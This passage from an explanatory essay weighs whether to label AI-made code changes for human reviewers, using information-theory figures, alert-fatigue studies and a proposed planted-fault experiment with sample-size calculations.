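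The real gain could be smaller. Some faults are hard for both reviewers to find, so 28 joint misses is a best case. The AI checker's hit rate is also uncertain, because Shen and colleagues judged that the original request might not have required what the failing test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Colleagues may also follow an AI's "no problems found" less than half of the time, as English mammogram readers did when another reader found no problems.

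It takes less work to send the AI's findings back to the programmer before the colleague sees the change. The programmer fixes the faults that the AI correctly identified, and the colleague reviews the result without an AI verdict to copy. This leaves fewer disagreements to settle. But the programmer may also alter some of the 72 sound changes that the AI wrongly flagged, which could introduce new faults. The colleague may also read less carefully if they know that an AI has already checked everything.

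### When AI makes nearly everything

A label becomes less informative as AI-made work becomes more common. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If AI makes a share s of the work, an accurate yes-or-no source label carries

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) bits

on average. The table adds what the label implies about faults if 20% of AI-made changes and 10% of human-made ones are faulty.

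| Share made by AI | Information in the label | Expected fault rate without a label | Expected fault rate after an "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 15% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 18% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 19.5% | 20% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 19.9% | 20% |

When 95% of changes have the AI label, seeing it should move a reviewer's estimate of the chance of a fault by half a percentage point, which is too little to justify reading the change differently. The label can carry at most 0.29 bits of information about anything, and it carries only about 0.0025 bits about whether the change is faulty, compared with 0.014 bits when half of changes are labelled.

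Reviewers now learn more from a missing label than from a label, because a missing label lowers the expected fault rate from 19.5% to 10%. A project could therefore label only the human-written changes. This would keep most review screens uncluttered, but it would reward anyone who passed off AI work as their own, and reviewers might read the few human changes too leniently. More detailed labels would keep some of their value, for example by distinguishing code that a person had tested from code that nobody had opened, or one AI tool from another with a different track record.

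Labels based on risk can be much more informative than labels based on source. Suppose a rule marks the 20% of changes that touch payments, passwords or stored data, and half of these turn out to be faulty. About 12% of the remaining changes are then faulty, and the risk label provides about 0.09 bits of information about whether a change is faulty, 36 times as much as the source label. These figures are invented, and an organisation would need its own fault records to learn whether its rule works nearly as well. A bad rule would also make reviewers less careful with dangerous changes it left unmarked.

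How the tool assigns the risk matters. A label such as "The AI rates this change as high risk" gives a verdict, which could anchor the reviewer like any other verdict, while "This change touches the payment code" states a fact about the work.

Experiments with the public give slight support to risk-based labels. *Unspectacular Feed* cites social media research that tested labels saying an AI had made a post and labels warning that the post could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. Sharing a post is very different from approving code, though.

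Frequent labels may also stop attracting attention. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review of security warnings, describes a brain-imaging study in which the response to a warning weakened by the second viewing and kept weakening with each repetition. Attention recovered after a break, and changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that people take a routine disclaimer such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign that the system is honest.

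Evidence from working professionals is more mixed. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 American clinicians, who had received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. The researchers cite another study in which responses to an alert about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

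These results suggest that the number of alerts clinicians receive, and how often the same ones recur, may matter more than how long an alert has been in use. However, the clinicians weren't randomly assigned to receive more reminders, and ignoring a repeated reminder is often sensible. Clinicians are also expected to act on a reminder, whereas code reviewers can leave a source label unread. Still, a label on 95% of changes is so repetitive that reviewers have very little reason to keep noticing it.

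### Testing a policy

An organisation can test its policy by planting known faults. Alharbi's method is a good model. Each planted error contradicted something elsewhere in the same paper, so a careful reader could find it. Reviewers got credit only if they identified both where the error was and what was wrong. For code, the organisation would add a fault to a sound change, confirm with a test that the fault does harm, and make sure the change can't reach customers even if the reviewer approves it.

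The organisation then divides reviewers at random into two groups that see the same mixture of AI-made and human-made changes, some faulty and some sound. The first group sees no labels, while the second sees labels on a random selection of the AI-made changes, in the same proportion as the real policy would cover. The experimenters record hits, false alarms and reviewing time separately for labelled and unlabelled changes, and compare each set with the same changes in the first group. This measures the gain on labelled work and the loss on unlabelled work, which are both needed to calculate break-even coverage. Comparing labelled with unlabelled changes only within the second group would miss the loss, because if reviewers read unlabelled code less carefully, the labels would look more effective than they are.

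A useful third group would get instructions to be stricter instead of labels. If it does as well as the group with labels, the organisation doesn't need labels to catch more errors.

The number of judgements needed follows from the hit rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

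independent judgements of faulty items, where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. For a rise from 70% to 80%, this is about 293. Singh's experiment probably fell well short of this, and Tang's had 168 judgements of bugs in each group, from only 14 people.

Judgements by one person aren't independent, because some reviewers tend to find more faults than others. If each reviewer judges m faulty items and the correlation between their judgements is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 faulty items each and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 557 judgements, or 56 reviewers. Judgements of the same item by different reviewers can also be correlated, and the analysis should allow for this.

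If 10% of changes are faulty, as in much ordinary work, each reviewer must read 100 changes to see 10 faults. At 15 minutes per change, that takes 25 hours per reviewer, or 2,800 hours for two groups of 56. Making a third of the changes faulty would cut the total to 840 hours, but reviewers who notice that faults are common will flag changes more readily than they do at work. A small team doesn't have enough reviewer time for either version. It could pool its results with other teams or look only for a large effect, since detecting a rise from 60% to 80% takes about 82 independent judgements per group.

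Testing an AI reviewer is far cheaper than testing people. A new conversation carries over nothing from the previous one, so the same model can review the same patch under every label. Shen and colleagues used this paired design to compare levels of effort, and their experiment, including 810 main reviews, cost about $51 in model fees. An organisation could find out in an afternoon whether stated authorship changes its AI checker's reviews, before asking any colleague to review a patch with a planted fault.

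One test isn't enough for human reviewers. They may pay attention to a new label for a few weeks and then stop, and *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings shown to chatbot users, calls for longer trials for this reason. The coding tools will also change, and so will the faults they produce. The organisation should therefore repeat a smaller version of the test after several months, with new faults taken from bugs its reviewers recently missed.
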